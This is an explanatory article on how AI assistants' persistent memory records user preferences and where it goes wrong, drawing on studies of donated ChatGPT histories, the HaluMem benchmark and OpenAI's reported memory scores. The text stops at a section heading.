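# How the persistent memory of AI assistants misrecords user preferences

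## How does an assistant come to remember a user?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot have persistent memory, which means they can keep information about a user after a conversation ends and use it in later ones. A user might mention to ChatGPT in March that she is vegetarian, and in May ask it for a week of packed lunches. If the memory works, none of the lunches will contain meat, even though she has not mentioned her diet in the new chat. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of how the company rebuilt ChatGPT's memory, gives a similar example, saying that OpenAI can test whether a vegetarian user who asks for meal-prep ideas gets vegetarian ones.

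An assistant remembers a user through text that software outside the language model stores. The model itself is a very large set of numbers that turns a stretch of text into a likely continuation. These numbers are the same for every user and stay fixed during ordinary use, so they keep nothing from a conversation after it closes. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* calls Claude without memory a "stateless chat interface". To provide memory, the other software stores a sentence such as "User is vegetarian". When the user opens a new chat, it adds that sentence to the prompt, the full text from which the model generates its reply. A memory error therefore means that the stored sentence is wrong or that a correct sentence was used in the wrong place. Finding the cause requires tracing the sentence from the original conversation to the answer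 it ends up in.

### From a remark to an answer

An assistant remembers a user in five steps: it extracts a statement from a conversation, stores it, consolidates it with what is already stored, retrieves it, and uses it in an answer. Products arrange these steps differently, and some run two at once. Suppose a user wrote in March, "I'm vegetarian, what can I do with two tins of chickpeas tonight?"

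Extraction has to separate what to keep from that message and what to leave out. The vegetarian diet is a standing preference, which the user wants applied in future conversations until further notice. The chickpeas and the word "tonight" belong to a one-off request, which applies to a single task or occasion. Nobody labels the two for the assistant. Here the grammar helps, since "I'm vegetarian" describes a person and the rest asks about a meal. But "Something without meat, please" could be either, so the system has to guess.

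A standing preference also has a scope, meaning the situations, subjects and period in which it holds. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which announced the memory feature, gives the example of a user who likes meeting notes to have headlines, bullets and a list of action items at the bottom. That preference probably does not extend to condolence letters, but few users would think to say so.

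Users state some preferences more plainly than others. OpenAI lists instructions about how to respond ("don't bring up Stan again"), personal preferences or constraints ("I'm vegetarian"), and implicit preferences such as "I live near San Francisco", from which the system should work out that local options are the useful ones. In the last case the user states only where they live, so the system acts partly on its own inference.

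The model can save a memory during the chat, at the user's request or on its own judgement, or a background process can extract it from the conversation later. Either way, the result is usually a short third-person sentence. When "I'm vegetarian" becomes "User is vegetarian", the memory omits the chickpeas, the evening and her reason for bringing it up, but loses nothing of value. With a vaguer remark, the memory may omit the words that limited its scope.

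A memory entry is the sentence that goes into the store. In spring 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to print its entries. *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, shows their form: a numbered line with a date, such as "The user likes ice cream and cookies", dated 2 May 2025. An entry's provenance is the record of where it came from: who said it, when, and whether the user stated it or the system inferred it. Of these details, an entry in this form records only the date. OpenAI also noted in 2024 that memories were not linked to specific conversations. Our vegetarian's entry would be stored without the chickpea question that could explain it.

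The next step is consolidation, which merges, rewrites or deletes stored memories to keep them short and current. Say that over the following weeks the user mentions that she cooks in bulk on Sundays and cannot stand aubergine. A consolidating process might combine the entries into one line about a vegetarian who batch-cooks and avoids aubergine. Microsoft says that Copilot merges related memories and updates outdated details. In an example from OpenAI, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. The process can make that update from the date alone. But a diet has no set end date, so if the user starts eating fish in August, the process can only detect the change from something she says.

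In May the user asks about packed lunches, and the system has to retrieve the entry it stored about her. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the misuse of long-term memory, formally describes the simplest arrangement. The store is a set of statements, M = {m₁, …, mₙ}. The software adds the user's query, q, after these statements to form a prompt, p = [M ∥ q], where the double bar means putting one text after the other. The model f then generates an answer, y ~ f(· | p), which means that y is sampled according to the probabilities f assigns to possible answers, given p.

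In this arrangement, every prompt includes every stored statement, so "User is vegetarian" precedes a question about tax as well as one about packed lunches. Other products include only a subset of M that the software selects based on q. They run the opposite risk, that the software omits the entry when the user needs it.

Under this formula, the model generates its answer from M and q together. The original conversation does not appear in p, so the model cannot check an entry against what the user said. Unless an entry's wording reveals it, p also doesn't show whether the entry was a guess, concerned only one evening, or stopped being true last year. Pulipaka and colleagues take M as given and study how models use it, but whether M is accurate depends on the three earlier steps.

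Use is the last step, and it can fail even when M is right. Willison (2026), in *llm-memory*, a software developer's collected blog posts on memory, describes giving ChatGPT a photograph of his dog in 2025 and asking for the dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added the costume, but also a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. He had not asked for a sign or named the town. When he asked about it, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting of the photo and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. A model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence about the cause, but the profile that Willison later got ChatGPT to print did contain a line placing him in Half Moon Bay. The stored fact was correct but irrelevant to the picture he had requested.

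### Lists, profiles and written instructions

The contents of M can come from three sources. Saved memories are separate entries written at the user's request or by the assistant on its own judgement. Synthesized memory is a profile that a background process writes and rewrites from many past conversations; OpenAI calls its process "dreaming". Instructions are text that the user writes. In ChatGPT they are called custom instructions, which OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, defines as direct guidance about what ChatGPT should know and how it should respond.

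Saved instructions avoid one source of error because the user chooses the words, so software doesn't have to extract a preference from a conversation. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as an example of what to save. The user chose the word "always", so software doesn't have to decide whether she meant tonight or permanently. The instruction can still become outdated, and the model can still apply it where it doesn't make sense.

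A saved memory usually starts from something the user said at an identifiable moment, though the assistant may have chosen the wording. A synthesized profile draws on several conversations, so it may contain statements that the user never made in any one of them. The profile that Willison published described him as an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans, based on conversations about pelican migration, pelican jokes and fictional pelican scenarios. He did not call this false, but he protested that he has other interests. On the whole, he thought the model showed good taste in what it kept. TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* reports a similar mixture from Google's product, with a remarkably clear picture overall but some confusion between the reviewer's real interests and the experiments the reviewer had run on Gemini. Both are technology writers who examined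 their own accounts and use assistants in ways most people do not, so their experience is weak evidence of how often such confusions occur.

### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT has gone through all these forms in a little over two years. OpenAI announced memory, then a list of saved memories, on 13 February 2024 as a test with a small share of users. It launched the feature that April and had extended it to Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise accounts by September. According to Rehberger's post, the model wrote entries with a tool named "bio", and the software copied the list, with dates, into a section of the system prompt, the text that precedes the user's first message.

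OpenAI's accounts differ on how much this version remembered without being asked. The announcement told users that they could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it gather details itself. In its example, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish and later gets a birthday card design with a jellyfish on it. In 2026, OpenAI wrote that saved memories had relied on strong cues, such as an explicit instruction to remember a trip, and compared the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. OpenAI was promoting a new system when it wrote this, but the two accounts are consistent if the model did write entries on its own but seldom. OpenAI also said that entries went out of date and that nothing routinely revised them.

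On 10 April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, at first for Plus and Pro subscribers. Free users got a lighter version from 3 June, with only short-term continuity. Writing on Embrace The Red, Rehberger found that ChatGPT did not search old chats, although many people assumed it did. He asked three times about very specific conversations from a year or so earlier, and ChatGPT had no trace of them. Instead, he found a profile of himself in the system prompt. For his main account, it held 15 notes on how he liked responses to look, 8 summaries of past topics and 14 facts about him, along with around 40 recent chats (his own messages, without the replies) and a block of data about his account and device.

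One of those notes recorded that he preferred structured formatting and often asked for XML, JSON or code blocks. It was tagged "Confidence=high", as was every other entry he saw. A tag that is the same on every entry cannot help the model tell a firm preference from a loose inference.

This evidence is not fully reliable, because Rehberger obtained the profile by asking the model to print its own prompt, and models can invent text when they do this. He found that ChatGPT had moved items from one section into another and reported "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. He repeated the work on a second account, and Willison got the same section headings from a third. The general structure is probably right for spring 2025, but any single line may be wrong.

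OpenAI now describes the April 2025 feature as the first version of dreaming, and calls it "Dreaming V0". It ran alongside the list of saved memories, which OpenAI had used alone in 2024, and the company says it was never good enough to work without that list. In June 2026 OpenAI began to release "Dreaming V3", which is meant to work on its own. Plus and Pro users in the United States got it first. OpenAI planned to bring it to free accounts in the following weeks, after cutting the computing needed to serve them roughly fivefold. OpenAI reports that the new system does better on the company's own tests.

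The rebuilt system continually updates a broad summary and no longer depends on user requests. It also draws on more sources, which according to OpenAI can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT looks for relevant context in the history only when that seems likely to improve the answer. Users can see an overview of the profile, called the memory summary, but it may leave out some of what ChatGPT uses. Some users can also switch back to the older list.

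A list that is updated only on strong cues will mostly err by missing things and going out of date. A profile inferred from everything the user has typed should miss less and stay more current, but it has many more chances to infer something the user did not mean.

### Claude, Gemini and Copilot

Anthropic has recently moved in nearly the opposite direction. Willison reported, from his own tests and those of the developer Shlok Khemani, that in September 2025 Claude began each conversation with no memory of earlier ones and consulted old chats only through visible searches. The same month, Anthropic introduced a synthesized summary for business customers. The version Anthropic now documents as "legacy" was refreshed every 24 hours and supplied context to every new conversation outside a project.

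The current version drops the daily summary. Instead, Claude saves individual topics during the chat, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation has the new date. Projects have their own memory. Searching past chats remains a separate feature for paying users. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The user sees each search as it happens.

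Gemini keeps a profile of the user and decides, when she asks a question, whether to draw on her personal data. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* explains that Gemini builds the profile from past chats and can do so only while the user's "Keep Activity" setting is on. Google's *Personal Intelligence* says Gemini analyses the prompt and determines whether the user's instructions, past chats or data from connected Google apps could help with the answer. Those apps include Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, so an entry about a user's tastes may not come from anything she told the assistant.

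Gemini's memory of a user can also come from another company's assistant. Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* describes how users can ask a rival chatbot to write out what it has stored about them and paste the reply into Gemini. Claude has a similar import feature. The imported text is one model's description of the user, without the conversations it was based on.

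Microsoft sells two products under the Copilot name. It says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, uses memories it saves automatically from chats, inferences from the chat history, and custom instructions, with separate controls for each. Microsoft says the consumer Copilot remembers key details, such as a name, interests and goals, and adds an item when the user asks it to. The consumer version also personalizes from activity in Bing, MSN and the Edge browser if the user leaves the "Microsoft usage data" setting on, according to Microsoft's privacy controls page. Microsoft describes only in general terms how Copilot chooses which memories to use for a given question.

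Assistants can treat the same remark differently. Engadget illustrates Gemini's memory with a user who mentions being lactose intolerant and then gets no suggestions for milk-based products. Anthropic keeps health matters out of Claude's memory unless the user opts in, and Microsoft designs consumer Copilot never to personalize on health-related information. A user who moves between assistants could reasonably expect all of them to know about the lactose intolerance.

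### Where errors enter

A passing remark becomes a standing preference when the system, at extraction, keeps the wish but drops the words that tied it to one occasion. Misattribution, or recording as the user's own a trait or preference that belongs to someone or something else, also happens at extraction, as when "my sister is vegan" is recorded as a fact about the user. Storage then keeps the statement without the provenance that would let anyone question it later. A stale memory, an entry that was once true and no longer is, survives when consolidation fails to revise or remove it. Consolidation can also create an error by merging two narrow preferences into one broad one. Retrieval goes wrong when it leaves out a relevant entry or brings in an irrelevant one. When the model uses what was retrieved, it may apply an accurate entry outside its scope, as with the sign behind Willison's dog.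 If the user builds on an answer shaped by a wrong entry, the system treats her next messages as fresh evidence at extraction.

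## How accurate are the memories that assistants store?

A stored sentence about a user can go wrong at any step between the conversation and the assistant's answer. Researchers and companies have published accuracy figures ranging from about 30% to well over 80%. These figures are hard to compare because an entry can be accurate in three senses. It is faithful if the conversation supports it, true if it describes the user correctly, and wanted if the user would like the assistant to use it in later conversations.

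An entry can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a user who is writing a short story types, "I'm a butcher in Leeds, what's in my fridge?" If the model stores "User is a butcher", the entry is faithful to her words but false. If it stores "User is vegetarian" because she once asked how to press tofu, the entry may be true, but only by luck. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a ChatGPT entry which records that the user hadn't known what a Gantt chart was and had since learned. That entry is probably faithful and true, but a user would be unlikely to ask an assistant to keep it.

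Anyone with the transcript can check whether a memory entry is faithful to the conversation. Checking whether it is true requires the user or an outside record, and only the user can say whether she wants it stored. Researchers have mostly had transcripts, so they know much more about whether entries are faithful than about whether they are true or wanted.

### What ChatGPT wrote about 65 people

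Dash and colleagues studied memory entries from the real accounts of 80 regular ChatGPT users, whom they recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants requested their ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law, which lets people get a copy of the data a company holds about them, and then donated the histories. Each participant had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe, and nearly three-quarters were men.

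The histories include a log of each use of "bio", the tool that writes saved memories. The researchers searched for the tool's confirmation messages and traced each one back to the entry and the user message just before it. They found 2,050 entries from 65 people; the other 15 had none. The entries came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages, so even in these conversations the model wrote only about one entry for every eleven messages. Because the method relies on the log, it finds entries as the model first wrote them, including any that someone later deleted.

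Only 84 of the 2,050 entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the researchers detected a request to remember or forget something. They detected requests by searching for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save" and "forget". This method can miss requests such as "From now on, use metric units" and can wrongly count a question about a grocery store. The listed terms are also English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But even if the search missed half of all requests, the model would still have stored more than 90% of the entries without being asked.

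Users did not request 96% of the entries in this sample, though the model may still have needed a strong cue before writing them, as OpenAI says. An unrequested entry can be accurate, but a request is the only direct evidence in these histories that a user wanted something kept.

About 38% of the entries recorded a desire, a category that covers preferences, wishes, aspirations and goals. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the entries and found that 52% mentioned some mental state, and that 73% of those recorded a desire. Two of the researchers labelled a sample themselves and agreed with the model 93% of the time on average.

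### Why the 84% figure does not measure truth

In their abstract, Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories are "directly grounded in user context", and they take this to indicate that ChatGPT represents conversations faithfully. The number comes from counting words. For an entry m and a text c, they calculated

overlap(m, c) = (words of m that also appear in c) ÷ (words of m)

and 84% is the average over all entries. (Strictly, they counted tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.)

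A wrong entry can share more words with the user's message than a correct one. If a user writes "I'm not vegetarian, but my sister is" and the model stores "User is vegetarian", two of the entry's three words appear in the message, an overlap of 67%. If the user writes "I'm vegetarian" and the model stores "Avoids meat", the entry is correct but the overlap is zero.

The result also depends heavily on what c includes. When c was only the message that triggered the entry, the average overlap was 47%. Adding the user's earlier messages in the same conversation raised it to 63%, adding the entries already written during that conversation raised it to 70%, and adding entries from past conversations raised it to 84%. A longer text will contain more of an entry's words by chance. The longest version also includes entries the model wrote earlier, so part of the 84% may come from new entries repeating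 their wording.

A separate test in the same study gives better evidence. The researchers had GPT-4o read each entry alongside the user's messages and earlier entries, and rate from 1 to 5 how well they supported it. With the fullest context, GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. The 65 people had an average of about 32 entries each. At these rates, a person with 32 entries would have four or five that were inferred and about three that were weakly supported, unsupported or contradicted.

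The inferences are often reasonable. One participant asked for cheap meals that would give more energy through the day, and ChatGPT stored that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. GPT-4o rated this memory as logically inferred. After a request for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored that the user liked Nirvana, which GPT-4o rated as only "weakly supported".

Some of the low ratings are probably too harsh, because GPT-4o did not see uploaded files or ChatGPT's replies. In one case, a user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT stored the user's name. GPT-4o rated the entry unsupported, although the name may well have been in the file. Another user asked for a more interesting occupation for someone, apparently a character, and ChatGPT stored that the occupation was now creative director of a sustainable fashion brand. ChatGPT probably suggested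 that detail itself, in which case the entry is faithful to the conversation as a whole, though nothing the user wrote supports it.

High ratings can also be misleading, because they measure only whether an entry follows from what the user wrote. GPT-4o correctly rated an entry about a user preparing for a job interview as an accurate paraphrase, but a few weeks later the entry would be false and its rating would be the same. The test also can't detect that a preference lapsed the next day, or that a butcher the user wrote about was fictional.

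Two of the researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings on 50 entries, ten for each point on the scale. They agreed with each other 99% of the time and with GPT-4o 93.7% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4o could judge whether the text supported an entry, although the sample is small. It doesn't show whether the entries were true, since the researchers knew the participants only through their transcripts. As the researchers note, GPT-4o was also the model the participants had been talking to, so it may have been more likely to accept the kind of inference it makes itself.

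### A larger sample of entries

In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, a 2026 post in his newsletter, Garimella analysed 12,112 memory entries from 766 of the roughly 1,200 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories. His sample is more international and includes users from India, Brazil and Pakistan. He used GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, to label each entry for contents such as names, health information and details about other people.

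About 65% of the entries held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user likes to work, such as a wish for concise replies with bullet points. Names appeared in 14.6% of entries; jobs, employers and other economic details in 5.8%; locations in 4.2%; and family details in 3.7%. Another 5.8% contained identifying information about real people other than the user, including children, spouses and coworkers. More than a quarter of users had at least one such entry, so the system has many chances to confuse users with the people around them.

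Garimella also found 84 entries, 0.7% of the total, that he classed as highly sensitive. One contained a MySQL username and password from a student's database homework. An exact copy of the password would be faithful to what the student typed, and it may really be the student's password. But the student had typed it to get help with an exercise, and probably did not want ChatGPT to carry it into every later conversation. Another entry recorded a user's belief that they might have antisocial personality disorder. If consolidation shortened this to "User has antisocial personality disorder", the entry would become inaccurate, because it would state a diagnosis that nobody had made.

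Only 0.6% of the entries showed any sign that the user had asked for them. Dash and colleagues found a higher but still small share, 4%, in a different sample of users, whose messages they searched for particular words.

Garimella's post is much weaker evidence on accuracy. GPT-5 labelled whether the user had stated each memory or the system had inferred it, and a second step looked for contradictions within each user's list, but Garimella gives no results for either. He says the analysis took a few hours with AI coding tools and less than $10 in computing fees, calls it a first pass, and warns that the results may not be fully correct. The analysis has not been peer-reviewed, and he doesn't report checking the labels against human ones. When Dash and colleagues checked their own labels of personal data this way, the human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o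 only 74% of the time. GPT-5 may do better, but percentages like 3.7% and 5.8% could easily change if people checked the labels.

### Invented users with known facts

Neither of these studies could measure which facts ChatGPT should have stored but didn't. That requires a complete list of facts about each user, which Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) obtained in *HaluMem* by inventing the users. They wrote a script for each of 20 fictional people, with a background, a career, relationships, and six to eight preferences in areas such as food, music and film. Many of these details change over the years. Language models then turned the scripts into long conversations with an assistant, annotated with 14,948 facts, which the benchmark calls memory points. People who checked 700 of the sessions judged 95.7% of the items correct. Because the users exist only in the scripts, a memory entry that is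 faithful to the conversation is also true of the user.

HaluMem measures extraction, updating and question answering separately. Chen and colleagues describe how a memory system produces an answer in two formulas:

M̂ = U(E(D))

ŷⱼ = A(R(M̂, qⱼ), qⱼ)

A memory system extracts facts from the dialogue and uses them to update what it has already stored. For each question, it retrieves the relevant entries, and the assistant uses them to answer. Most earlier tests report only the share of final answers that are correct. Readers can't tell from this score whether a wrong answer occurred because the system missed the fact, failed to revise it, or stored it correctly but still produced a bad answer.

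For extraction, there are three main measures:

recall = facts correctly extracted ÷ facts that should have been extracted

accuracy = total support score of stored entries ÷ number of stored entries

false memory resistance = planted falsehoods ignored ÷ planted falsehoods

An entry gets full credit for accuracy if the dialogue or the reference list supports everything in it, partial credit if they support some of it, and none if they support none of it. The planted falsehoods are things the assistant mentions about the user that the user never confirms. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the assistant mentions the support of the user's friends Linda and Mark, the user replies about Linda and Joseph, and the memory system stores Mark. They also give an example of a misrecorded preference, in which a user explains that a new fascination with parrots has made her reconsider her old dislike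 of them, and the system stores "Dislikes parrots".

An update counts as correct only if the new entry contains all the changed information and replaces the old one. Otherwise it is usually either a hallucination, where the system stores something false about the change, or an omission, where it stores nothing new or leaves out a key detail. The benchmark similarly classifies answers to questions as correct, hallucinated or incomplete.

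Chen and colleagues tested five memory products, one of them in two versions. Developers build these products into their own assistants, and the benchmark does not cover the memory in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot. GPT-4o did the scoring. These are the results on HaluMem-Medium, the version with the shorter histories, which average about 160,000 tokens per user:

| System | Recall | Accuracy of entries | Planted falsehoods ignored | Updates correct | Updates omitted | Questions answered correctly |
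|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mem0 (graph version) | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 75.2% | 54.7% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% |

(Zep does not let outsiders list everything it extracted from a session, so Chen and colleagues could not test its extraction.)

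MemOS missed about a quarter of the facts it should have stored, and the other systems tested on extraction missed more than half. They did better on the facts that the benchmark marks as important. Weighting each fact by its importance raises Mem0's recall from 42.9% to 65.0%.

The low accuracy scores come mostly from entries about subjects outside the benchmark's reference list. Entries about subjects on the list were between 86% and 92% accurate for every system. But only 10,556 of the 16,291 entries Mem0 stored were about those subjects. If the published percentages are averages over all entries, the other 5,735 scored only about 14% on average. Memobase has the best score for ignoring planted falsehoods, but it also missed 85% of the real facts, so it may have ignored the falsehoods only because it missed most of the relevant information, true or false. It stored 17,081 entries, more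 than Mem0, but only 5,443 were about subjects on the list, and its accuracy was the lowest of all.

Every system tested on both tasks did worse at updating memories than at extracting them, and nearly all the update failures were omissions. Fewer than 2% of updates were hallucinations, but Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a success. A system that never stored the original fact has nothing to revise, so there were few cases in which a system could have hallucinated an update.

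Mem0 made only a quarter of the updates correctly but still answered over half of the questions correctly. However, 46% of the questions either ask about something the user never mentioned or contain a false premise. A system can get the first kind right by saying it has no information, and Chen and colleagues report that all the systems did comparatively well on both kinds. They did much worse on questions that involved several steps of reasoning, a change over time, or applying a known preference to a new situation, as an assistant must when a vegetarian asks for a week of packed lunches.

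HaluMem-Long uses the same users and facts, but adds unrelated questions about maths and general knowledge until each history reaches about a million tokens. Mem0 almost stopped recording, and its recall fell from 42.9% to 3.2%. Supermemory found more of the facts than before, 53.0%, but it stored more than three times as many entries, and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 29.7%. Real users also mix personal remarks with a lot of other material, so the results on the shorter histories may overstate how well these systems work.

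HaluMem shares several authors with the paper that introduced MemOS, and MemOS has the best recall, updating and question-answering scores. HaluMem's code and data are public, so others can repeat the test, but the ranking warrants caution until someone independent does. The finding that every system misses many facts is more credible, because it holds for MemOS too.

HaluMem's accuracy of around 60% doesn't contradict the finding that GPT-4o rated 77% of memories in real ChatGPT accounts as stated or paraphrased. The two studies covered different products and scored them differently, and Chen and colleagues deliberately put falsehoods into their conversations.

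### OpenAI's own scores

The only scores for ChatGPT's rebuilt memory come from OpenAI, which tested it in three ways. A recall test checks whether ChatGPT uses a fact from an earlier chat when a question depends on it, such as which camera a user owns when she asks what flash equipment to buy. A preference test checks whether answers respect what the user likes or needs. A third test checks whether ChatGPT stays current, using questions whose right answers change over time. OpenAI compared saved memories from 2024, saved memories combined with Dreaming V0 in 2025, and Dreaming V3 from 2026.

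OpenAI published the results as charts. *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, a report by the news site The Decoder, says the score for preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, but it doesn't name the year of the lower figure. *How OpenAI's Dreaming V3 Rewires ChatGPT's Memory from the Ground Up*, Chaudhary's post on a site for developers, appears to give 55.3% for 2025, which would make 31.4% the score for 2024. The Decoder also reports that staying current improved the most, by 22.9 points in a year. That would be wrong if preferences had risen by about 40 points over the same year, so the 31.4% is more likely from 2024.

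| Test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% (probable year) | 55.3% (from Chaudhary only) | 71.3% |
| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large improvements, but on OpenAI's own test the newest system still fails to follow a preference more than a quarter of the time. It does worse on preferences than on recall or staying up to date.

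Chaudhary takes the recall score to mean that roughly one fact in six is wrong or missing. But the test scores ChatGPT's answers rather than the entries in its memory. ChatGPT might have the right fact in memory and fail to retrieve it, or retrieve it and still give a poor answer. HaluMem's separate tests are meant to solve this problem, but OpenAI has not published separate scores for each step.

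OpenAI also doesn't say how many questions it used, how it chose them, or whether it used the same language model across the three years. If the model changed too, some of the improvement may have come from a better model using the same memories. The scores are for the paid version, so they may not apply to free accounts.

As OpenAI describes them, the tests check whether ChatGPT uses a memory when it should. Nothing in the description suggests that ChatGPT loses marks for using one when it shouldn't, such as by adding a sign with the user's home town to a picture of a dog. In one of OpenAI's own demonstrations, a user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. ChatGPT has a memory that the user dislikes cramped seating when eating alone, so it ranks the city's hawker centres, the open-air food halls that draw many visitors, last among its suggestions. OpenAI presents this as a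 good answer, and it may be one. But only the user could say whether the memory should have affected the ranking, because someone who avoids crowded restaurants at home might happily accept cramped seating for one dinner in Singapore.

### What users themselves would say

The researchers in these studies did not ask users whether the entries about them were true. Dash and colleagues were best placed to ask, since they had recruited 80 people and had their entries, but they report no ratings from these participants. Researchers could show each participant a sample of their entries and ask whether each was true when ChatGPT stored it, whether it is true now, and whether they want ChatGPT to use it. They could also ask what was missing, which neither study of real accounts measured.

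The result of such a study is hard to predict. The share of true entries could be higher than 77%, since many of the inferences may be right and some of the "unsupported" entries came from files that GPT-4o never saw. It could also be lower, because people ask questions for friends, write in the voice of characters, and change their minds. Users might also misjudge the entries, rejecting an accurate one because it is unflattering or accepting a wrong one because it describes the person they would like to be.

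The studies of real accounts also cover only ChatGPT's list of saved memories, not its synthesized profile. There may be no single message to check a sentence in that profile against. This would make it much harder for a researcher with the transcripts to judge whether the profile is faithful, so the user's own judgement would matter even more.

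## Why does a single remark become a standing preference?

When a ChatGPT user asked for "bands like Nirvana", the assistant stored "User likes Nirvana". The entry may well be true, since people who ask for bands like Nirvana usually like Nirvana, but the assistant recorded a request for a list of bands as a statement about the user's taste. Dash and colleagues, who found the entry in a donated account, point out that it relies on an assumption the user never stated.

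The user may have made the request to put together a playlist for a friend's birthday or to write a quiz about the 1990s, but the entry records neither the occasion nor the purpose. It also doesn't show how certain the inference was, because ChatGPT could have written the same words about someone who had typed "Nirvana are my favourite band". The entry has no stated scope either, so it would apply equally to playlists for the gym and for a dinner party, even if the user wanted Nirvana only at the gym.

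Part of the problem is that the entry is a short sentence with a verb like "likes", which describes a lasting state. "User asked for bands like Nirvana on 3 May" would keep more of the evidence, but it would take up more space, and in every later chat the model would have to work out what the request meant.

According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store short-lived facts unless the user asks it to. They think their data fit this policy, because the entries about mental states record desires and intentions much more often than emotions, and they regard desires as more durable. But they classified the entries by their wording, and ChatGPT's wording may make a short-lived need look like a long-term goal. For example, it recorded a request for cheap, energizing meals as a wish to improve energy levels through diet, when the user may have only needed help with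 one week's shopping. A system that rewrote every one-off request as a desire would appear to follow the policy on this measure.

### How much one request reveals

An illustrative calculation shows how much uncertainty an entry can hide. Suppose that 5% of users are vegan. In a given month, 90% of vegans ask for a vegan recipe, and so do 10% of everyone else, because they have a vegan guest coming or have run out of eggs. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a user who asks is vegan:

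P(vegan | request) = (0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 32%

Out of 1,000 users, 140 ask for a vegan recipe, and 45 of those are vegan. If the model stores "User is vegan" for all 140, without recording the 68% chance that each is not, it is wrong about 95 of them.

Vegans are nine times as likely as other people to ask, but in this example there are nineteen times as many other people, so most of the people who ask are not vegan. The result also depends heavily on how often non-vegans ask. If only 2% of them requested a vegan recipe each month, the probability that someone who asked was vegan would be 70%, and if 30% did, it would be 14%.

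Now suppose the user writes "I'm vegan", and that 90% of vegans but only 0.1% of others would write this in a given month. The probability that the user is vegan is then 0.045 ÷ 0.04595, or about 98%. The model could store "User is vegan" in both cases, and in a later chat the note would not show whether the probability was 98% or 32%.

Repetition helps, but often less than it seems. If the same user asks for another vegan recipe the next month, and the two requests are independent, the probability rises to 81%. But the requests are often not independent, because a meat-eater who cooks for a vegan husband might ask every month for years.

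### Stretching a remark over time, subject and category

A single remark becomes a standing preference when the system generalizes over time, recording a request about one day as if it applied every day. For example, a user who ate too much at lunch writes "No meat tonight, please", and the system stores that she prefers meals without meat.

When a memory system generalizes over subject, it treats a request about one task as a preference for all tasks. For example, a user asks for a formal tone in a cover letter, the system stores "User prefers formal writing", and the assistant later drafts a stiff birthday message.

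Generalization over category replaces a specific thing with a broader class. For example, the assistant records a liking for sushi as a liking for Asian food, then recommends a Sichuan restaurant to someone who can't stand chilli.

An assistant can overgeneralize one remark in several of these ways. If a user writes "Keep it short, I'm on my phone" and the assistant records "User prefers short answers", the entry applies the request to later days and other subjects.

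Correcting an assistant doesn't always stop it from applying a remark too broadly. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants remember the way people like to work with them, describes a user who asks the assistant, in a personal session, to work on one task at a time. The assistant's memory files record this under a general heading about how to proceed. The user corrects the assistant in a later work session, but the files record the correction only as an exception for closely related items. When a new work task calls for the assistant to organize the topics, three of the four models tested still take them one at a time on every attempt.

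With this kind of memory, the assistant carried a setting from one context into the other in 26.9% of the pairs that tested this, though the memory also helped it keep up with preferences that changed over time. In this example, the user gave enough information to separate work from home, but the system lost it by recording the original request too broadly.

To find genuine preferences in real conversations, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had to filter two public collections of about a million chats each for *MemBubble*. They removed conversations made up mostly of translation, proofreading, summarizing and similar tasks, because people's wishes there are usually temporary. They also removed role-play, where a character's traits can look like the user's.

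A language model then extracted preferences from what was left and had to quote the user's own words as evidence for each. Even so, Tan and colleagues warn that an extracted preference may go beyond what the user said. They therefore had a model from another family check that each preference was accurate and not too broad, and kept only those that two further models both judged clear and stable. A product like ChatGPT that writes an entry during a chat has to make all these distinctions while answering the user.

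### What MemFail tests

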